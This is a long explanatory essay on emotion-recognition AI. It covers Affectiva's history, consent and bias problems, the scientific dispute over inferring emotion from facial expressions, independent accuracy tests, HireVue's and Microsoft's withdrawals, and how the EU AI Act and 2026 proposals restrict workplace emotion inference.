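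The sum and the date come from el Kaliouby, who told the story at an event that AI Ethics Lab's *Talk* dates to 2019. O'Brien had reported in 2018 that the company turned down a CIA-backed venture fund, but he gave no amount or date, so this may or may not be the same offer. El Kaliouby also told him that Affectiva had shunned "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff". That policy dates to at least 2015, when Smithsonian magazine's *Smile, Frown, Grimace and Grin* described her resisting covert uses such as spotting shoplifters.

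In the same article, O'Brien raised the objection that if one company refuses the money, another will take it. He quoted a former Pentagon official who expected other companies to continue the drone-video work that Google was giving up. This does not undermine el Kaliouby's stated reason for refusing, which concerns what her own team should work on and whether users could trust Affectiva. But it does mean that one company's refusal offers the public little protection.

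Enforcing consent is harder. By 2015, Affectiva offered both the developer kit and an online service that analyzed videos uploaded by customers, but a video does not show whether the person in it agreed to be analyzed. Zijderveld said in 2019 that license agreements guarded against misuse and that the company had become "a lot more strict" about who got the technology, which suggests that its earlier controls were fairly loose.

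### Consent in front of an advertisement and in a van

Consent is the safeguard el Kaliouby has stressed most. She told Smithsonian magazine in 2015 that users should always have to opt in. She predicted that the usefulness of emotion-reading apps would come to outweigh people's worries, as had happened with GPS. By 2020 she considered consent non-negotiable, according to *Reading Your Face* (Hackford, 2020).

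The rule works reasonably well for ad testing. Zijderveld told MIT Technology Review that a market research firm recruits paid panelists, asks them to watch an ad at home, and requests permission to record and analyze their faces. Panelists who refuse lose, at most, the payment for one study.

Zijderveld said that people "quite quickly forget there's a camera there", and that this is useful because the client wants unfiltered reactions. The method therefore works best when viewers have stopped thinking about what they consented to at the start. Affectiva also used recordings from ad tests to train its software, which it then adapted for cars. Zijderveld didn't give the wording of the consent request, so it is unclear whether viewers who agreed to help test an ad also agreed to help build a driver monitor.

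Suppose a delivery company puts cameras in its van cabins and asks the drivers to sign a consent form. The cameras run all day, and the drivers' boss may see the results. A driver who refuses to sign may lose shifts or her job, so her signature is poor evidence that she agreed freely.

There is also a good reason not to let her refuse the camera. A drowsy driver can kill other people, and an opt-in rule would let the most tired drivers leave it off. If the camera prevents crashes, everyone's safety justifies using it without her consent. But safety justifies only drowsiness and distraction alerts inside the van, and gives her employer no reason to score her for anger or keep a record of her moods.

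El Kaliouby has recognized part of this problem. Hackford reports that she wants to reduce the "power asymmetry" between people and the technology companies that profit from their data. But an employer's power over a driver is different, and there she has been more enthusiastic than cautious. In her World Economic Forum article she imagined a "co-bot", a robot that would work alongside people and detect whether they were "feeling up to the job on a given day". She also told her Chicago audience that teachers could use Emotion AI to measure how well students absorb their lessons, though students are in much the same position as the van driver.

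Some places use emotion AI without asking for consent. The Partnership on AI described 2019 as an apparent turning point, when stores were using AI to estimate shoppers' moods and choose which ads to show on public screens. Shoppers walking past these screens have no practical way to opt in.

Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to computers, raised an objection that even perfect consent would not resolve. "Why would you want a computer to know if you're sad?" she asked in the Smithsonian profile. She accepted emotion-reading machines in dangerous settings such as outer space, but worried about people turning to them for companionship. El Kaliouby agreed that people spend too much time with their devices, but she thought the trend was irreversible and, in the magazine's paraphrase, that "we might as well make the best of it."

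### What diverse data can fix

El Kaliouby took bias seriously for commercial as well as moral reasons. She wrote in Inc. that biased software wouldn't work in the real world. In *How to Humanize Technology and Mitigate Bias in AI* (Hendrick), she recalled a luxury carmaker that sent Affectiva test data showing only blond, blue-eyed people. Affectiva sent it back with a reminder that "your drivers don't all look like this". Affectiva also tied bonuses to work on reducing bias. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Empathy and Regulation* (Moore, 2018), she argued that a team without diversity won't think about how its software works on a woman wearing a hijab.

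All this can make the software fairer in one respect. Suppose Affectiva tests it on 1,000 smiling people with lighter skin and 1,000 with darker skin, and it detects 950 smiles in the first group but only 800 in the second. Adding more darker-skinned faces to the training data could close this gap, the kind that worried Buolamwini, so that the software detects 950 smiles in each group.

But the software then counts a smile as evidence of joy. If 300 people in each group were smiling only to be polite, and the software detects their smiles as often as anyone else's, it will wrongly report joy for 285 of them in each group. The error rates are equal across the groups, but 30 percent of the "joy" results are wrong. Adding more faces can't fix this, because the additional pictures don't show what the people were feeling.

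Equal smile detection can hide a bias. If 100 people in one group and 300 in the other were smiling politely, the software would wrongly report joy for 95 in the first and 285 in the second. This worry is realistic because, as Zijderveld told MIT Technology Review, cultural norms affect how people express emotions.

Gender is easier to check than joy, because a tester can usually find out a person's gender without the photograph. Andrew McStay of the Emotional AI Lab made a broader point a month before the third summit. According to Emotional AI, he told an industry workshop that accuracy was not the only issue and people should ask "whether the right questions are being asked of the thing being sensed".

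It is unclear whether anyone on the three panels questioned whether software can read emotion from a face. The published accounts contain no such challenge, but they cover only one dilemma from 2017, a few remarks from 2018 and nothing that the panelists said in 2019. The question may have come up in the sessions, which Affectiva recorded. It offered the 2018 recordings to people who filled in a form, according to its *Emotion AI Summit 2018*. The closest remark on record is from another part of the 2017 summit, where Chao Wang, a scientist at Amazon, said that "emotions are complex and hard", according to Affectiva's recap. Affectiva took this as a reason to look beyond smiles to attention, empathy and other signals.

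Critics elsewhere were harsher. The AI Now Institute titled one section of its *AI Now 2018 Report* "The faulty science and dangerous history of affect recognition".

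## Can software read emotion? The scientific dispute and the legal response

Software can detect a smile in a video fairly well. Scientists disagree about the next step, in which a program like Affectiva's treats the smile as evidence of joy.

### The inference in dispute

That step works only if people who feel an emotion usually make a particular expression, which psychologists call reliability, and people who make that expression usually feel that emotion. The second condition requires specificity, meaning that people rarely make the same face when they feel something else.

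The best-known review of both claims, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), came out in July 2019, three months before the last Emotion AI Summit. It examined research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults from rich countries and small remote societies, in infants and children, and in people born blind. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (Child Emotion Lab, 2019), an announcement by a co-author's laboratory. It named Affectiva among the companies that claimed they could already read emotions from faces.

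Barrett and her co-authors used a scale from earlier research that rates the evidence for a link between an emotion and a facial expression. The evidence is strong if people make the expected face in 70 to 90 percent of cases, moderate at 40 to 69 percent, and weak at 20 to 39 percent. The largest statistical summary they cite pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22 percent of emotional episodes, and the rate was no higher than 35 percent for any single emotion. People scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they don't scowl.

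Less is known about specificity, because most studies don't report how often people make an expression without feeling the matching emotion. The available examples are not encouraging. In one field study, only 25 of 119 judo winners gave the full smile, with raised cheeks, that many psychologists regard as the sign of real happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted that smile better than the winners' reported happiness did.

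### Why a perfect scowl detector can be wrong about anger

Suppose a camera records drivers at 1,000 separate moments, and they are angry in 100 of them. If they scowl in 22 percent of the angry moments, the camera records 22 angry scowls. If they also scowl in 10 percent of the other 900 moments, because they are concentrating or the sun is in their eyes, it records 90 scowls without anger.

A program that detects facial movements with 100 percent accuracy would find all 112 scowls. If it labeled each one "anger", it would be right 22 times, or about 20 percent of the time, and would miss 78 of the 100 angry moments.

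The 10 percent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If drivers scowled in only 2 percent of the calm moments, there would be 18 false alarms and the "anger" label would be right 55 percent of the time. Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are calm, so a company that wants to sell anger scores has to measure that rate for its own setting.

The example also overstates the software's accuracy. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs tried to detect facial movements in pictures from everyday life. Barrett and colleagues report that the programs' agreement with expert human coders was below 83 percent, compared with roughly 90 to 99 percent for the best programs on well-lit, posed faces.

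### The case for reading faces

Barrett and colleagues also wrote that facial movements convey a range of social information, and they called for more research. Partnership on AI's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence* overstated their conclusion by describing the difficulties as "insurmountable".

Other researchers have found consistent patterns in how people use their faces. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues asked 5,833 people in six countries to copy faces from 4,659 natural photographs and rate what each expression meant. A neural network identified 28 kinds of facial meaning from more than 423,000 copied expressions, with strong evidence that 21 of them were universal. Several of the researchers worked for Hume AI, which sells software for measuring expression, though that doesn't make the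 data wrong.

The study, however, concerns what people think an expression means, and two people can agree that a face looks angry when the person is only concentrating. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* bears more directly on Affectiva's claim because it connects faces to what people felt. It used 45,231 videos of people reacting in North America, Europe and Japan to identify 12 dimensions of facial expression that vary with emotional experience. This is good evidence that faces and feelings are related across cultures. But a relationship found across 45,000 videos can still be too weak for an employer to infer what a particular driver felt at a particular moment.

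Even agreement between observers is weaker than it once looked. Many older experiments had people choose from a short list of emotion words, which raises agreement. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of northern Tanzania. Barrett and colleagues note that when Hadza participants chose their own words, 65 percent of the answers for a scowling face were "anger", but participants often used the same word for frowning and gasping faces.

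Context explains much of the disagreement. Barrett's favorite example, in *Context Reconsidered*, is a close-up of Serena Williams's face that is easy to misread until the full photograph shows her celebrating a win over her sister at the 2008 U.S. Open. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors posed for detailed scenarios covering 13 emotions, and only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise were moderately consistent. Viewers judged the same photographs differently when they also read the scenarios.

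El Kaliouby and Affectiva's answer to this was to measure voice, gesture and physiology as well as the face. That is reasonable, but an added signal helps only if it has a clearer link to emotion, and so far bodily signals do not have one. Skin conductance during anger can rise, fall or stay the same, according to Barrett and colleagues, and brain-imaging patterns that separate the emotions in one study tend not to reappear in the next.

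Information about the situation is more promising. A current general-purpose AI model can process the tennis court, the score and the crowd along with Williams's face, and will probably do better than a program given only a cropped face. That would answer part of Barrett's objection. It would also change what the software does, since much of the inference would then come from what has just happened to the person.

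Affectiva's original, limited use of the software, ad testing, is easier to defend. An advertiser doesn't need to know what any one viewer felt. If 300 of 1,000 viewers smile at one version of an ad and 150 smile at another, the difference is useful even if a third of the smiles in each group are only polite. Errors that affect both versions equally largely cancel out in the comparison, which doesn't happen when software scores a single driver, pupil or job applicant.

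### Independent tests of Affectiva's software

Outside researchers have tested Affectiva's emotion scores several times, mostly using software that is now old. In 2018, Stöckli and colleagues tested the software on standard pictures of people posing basic emotions. It identified the intended emotion 73 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for its rival Emotient, according to Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* reports that the Affectiva software's accuracy fell to 55 percent on video.

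Dupré and his colleagues ran the broadest comparison, using 937 short videos. About half showed people acting out an emotion on request, and the rest showed students reacting to film and television clips. Eight commercial programs and 14 human volunteers labeled each video with one of the six basic emotions, though the volunteers could also answer "no/other emotion". The volunteers matched the official label 72 percent of the time. Emotient's program came first among the eight at 62 percent, and Affectiva's came sixth at 50 percent. Random guessing among six labels would score about 17 percent.

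Affectiva's software did much better than chance but clearly worse than people. Most of the programs did worse on the spontaneous videos than on the acted ones, which matters because customers use these programs on people who aren't acting.

For the spontaneous videos, the database's creators had decided which emotion each clip showed, and nobody had checked their judgment. A "correct" answer therefore means that the software agreed with them, even if the student felt something else. Only three of the 470 spontaneous clips were labeled "anger", so the test provides almost no evidence of whether the software can recognize real anger.

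Joy has generally been the easiest emotion for software to read. *Facial Regulation During Dyadic Interaction* cites a study of clinical interviews in which Affectiva's joy scores agreed fairly well with trained human coders (0.73 out of 1), while its scores for other expressions diverged. *Measuring facial mimicry* objects that the company doesn't disclose exactly how its algorithm works, so researchers can't examine it in detail.

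Newer work has not changed this pattern much. *Facial Expression–Based Evaluation of the Emotion Estimation Software Kokoro Sensor*, a pilot study from February 2026, cites earlier research in East Asia in which a rival program recognized happiness and surprise but had trouble with anger, disgust, fear and sadness. *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, from the same month, notes that people in East Asian cultures often do significantly worse than Westerners at recognizing the standard faces for fear, surprise, anger and disgust. Software trained on those faces would have the same problem.

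In November 2026 Barrett's university returned to the subject in Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* The article recalls that in 2005 a program rated the Mona Lisa 83 percent happy, 9 percent disgusted, 6 percent fearful and 2 percent angry. Scientists had hoped that machine learning would settle the century-old argument over how to classify emotions. The article explains that it hasn't, partly because a program trained to sort faces into six categories will put every face into one or more of them, whether or not the categories are right.

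### HireVue: from the summit stage to withdrawal

Hiring is one area where a company can use these scores to make decisions about individuals. Loren Larsen, chief technology officer of the video-interview company HireVue, spoke at the 2018 summit. TechTarget's *AI models could help companies overcome human bias* reports his argument.

A HireVue data scientist built a model that rated job candidates' attractiveness from one to ten. Candidates who scored seven or higher were twice as likely to get hired as those who scored three. HireVue found no link between attractiveness and job performance, so Larsen concluded that interviewers were rewarding looks. HireVue responded by predicting performance with models that had no "human in the loop". These models analyzed what candidates said and how they said it, including facial expressions and emotion, using technology from Affectiva, the summit's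 host.

Larsen's evidence supports his claim that human interviewers are biased, but it doesn't show that his models were any better. They too drew conclusions from a candidate's face, inferring an emotion from a facial movement and then success in the job from the emotion. Both inferences are doubtful. A candidate who scowls while thinking hard could lose points because a model misreads the emotion. A human interviewer might make the same mistake, but a model repeats it for every employer that uses it.

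On 6 November 2019, three weeks after the last summit, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American rights group, filed a complaint against HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The group accused the company of "unfair and deceptive" practices, The Washington Post reported. It objected to secret algorithms that candidates couldn't check, and argued that HireVue misled people by denying that it used facial recognition.

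HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis from its assessments, and said it had stopped adding it to new ones early in 2020. The company said its analysis of candidates' language had improved so much that facial analysis no longer added much to its predictions. Its chief executive, Kevin Parker, also said the small benefit wasn't worth the concern it caused.

HireVue never conceded that its critics were right about the science, and the commission did not order the change. But its explanation still damages the case for facial analysis, because a company with a large collection of recorded interviews and a strong commercial reason to find value in analyzing faces decided it could do without it. HireVue kept its automated scoring of what candidates said, so the withdrawal met the objection to reading faces but not the one to secret algorithms.

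### Calls for limits and other withdrawals

In December 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research center in New York, called on regulators to ban "affect recognition" from important decisions about people's lives, such as hiring, insurance prices and school performance. It argued that the scientific basis was too contested for anyone to lose a job over the result. The proposed ban would still have allowed other uses, such as ad testing.

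Partnership on AI cites a British survey from September 2019 in which only 4 percent of people approved of analyzing job candidates' faces for personality and mood. The main academic conference on affective computing held its first panel on misuse of the technology that month.

Some companies had already pulled back for other reasons. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, stopped an emotion-classifying project when he learned that his team planned to train it on stock photographs. *Why Salesforce's Chief Scientist Shut Down an AI Project* (Shen, 2018) reported that he expected the system to label every old person grumpy. He objected to the training data, so better data might have resolved his concern.

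Microsoft went further in June 2022, when it announced that it would retire the feature that inferred emotions from faces. In 2018 its website had told customers that emotions such as anger and contempt were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions", a passage that Barrett and colleagues quote in their review. Microsoft now cited the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of applying such inferences across regions and groups of people, and privacy. It closed the feature to new customers immediately and gave existing ones a year, but kept the option of using the technology in tools for people with disabilities, such as its app for blind users.

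Picard had her own doubts about how people were using the field she founded. *What should we do with Emotion AI?* (Andalibi, Stark and colleagues, 2024), a conference panel proposal she co-wrote, quotes her as saying that some uses worried her so deeply that "it's causing me to pull back myself". She wanted safeguards, while others on the panel had called for bans.

### What the EU bans

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as AI for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which includes measurements of the face and voice. Neither this definition nor el Kaliouby's definition of Emotion AI covers mood analysis of typed text.

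The preamble to the Act gives the reasons, listing as key shortcomings of such systems "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett and her co-authors listed the same three problems in 2019, in almost the same words.

Since 2 February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Most other emotion recognition is legal but counts as high-risk, so its makers will have to manage risks, document how the system works and provide for human oversight. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July moved the Act's high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Emotion recognition falls under the earlier deadline. The Act also requires organizations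 that use these systems to inform the people exposed to them, with narrow exceptions for law enforcement.

The preamble draws one more line. Detecting a smile or a frown is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion, and neither is detecting physical states such as pain or fatigue. It gives the example of systems that detect tired drivers or pilots to prevent accidents. The rules therefore treat Affectiva's various uses quite differently:

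| Use | Position under the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|
| Drowsiness alert in a delivery van | Not emotion recognition |
| Anger score for the van's driver, sent to her boss | Banned since February 2025 |
| Anger score for someone driving their own car | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Joy score for a viewer testing an ad at home | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |
| Mood score for a call center worker | Banned since February 2025 |
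| Mood score for the customer on the line | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 |

EU vehicle-safety rules now require new cars to warn drivers about drowsiness and distraction, as the pink car at the 2018 summit did. This guarantees a market for driver monitoring, where Affectiva focused much of its work and which is the part of the business least related to emotion, while companies that use software to score emotions now face legal duties and a ban on using it at work.

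A carmaker could still argue that an anger score prevents road rage and so falls under the safety exception. It would need to show that the score detects anger well enough to improve safety, and the evidence on scowls suggests this would be hard.

### Mood monitoring at work in 2026

Companies are still interested in how their workers feel. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reported in August that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies interested in collecting such data, citing patent records. Microsoft's inclusion is striking after its 2022 withdrawal. The patent records show interest rather than products in use, because companies patent many things they never build.

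A California bill, AB 1883, would ban companies from using AI to work out how their staff feel (Rosanes, 2026, *California targets AI emotion recognition in the workplace*). In early October, *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (Santiago, 2026) described the planned statewide ban as also covering the collection of neural data.

The EU may soon loosen its position on brain data. The Russian radio station Govorit Moskva, citing the news outlet Rapporteur, reported that the European Commission plans to present a draft law on 15 December 2026 that could let employers use such data under certain conditions. The stated purposes are to help disabled workers fit in and to track fatigue, concentration and stress. Trade unions have criticized the plan, and the text may still change.

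Stress is the difficult item on that list because it is close to an emotion, whereas the AI Act treats fatigue as a physical state. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the safety exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress at work. An employer who wants to know how staff feel could relabel the question as one about stress or concentration, much as Affectiva stretched "Emotion AI" to cover drowsiness. Asking workers to opt in would not avoid the EU's ban on inferring their emotions, because the ban has no exception for consent.
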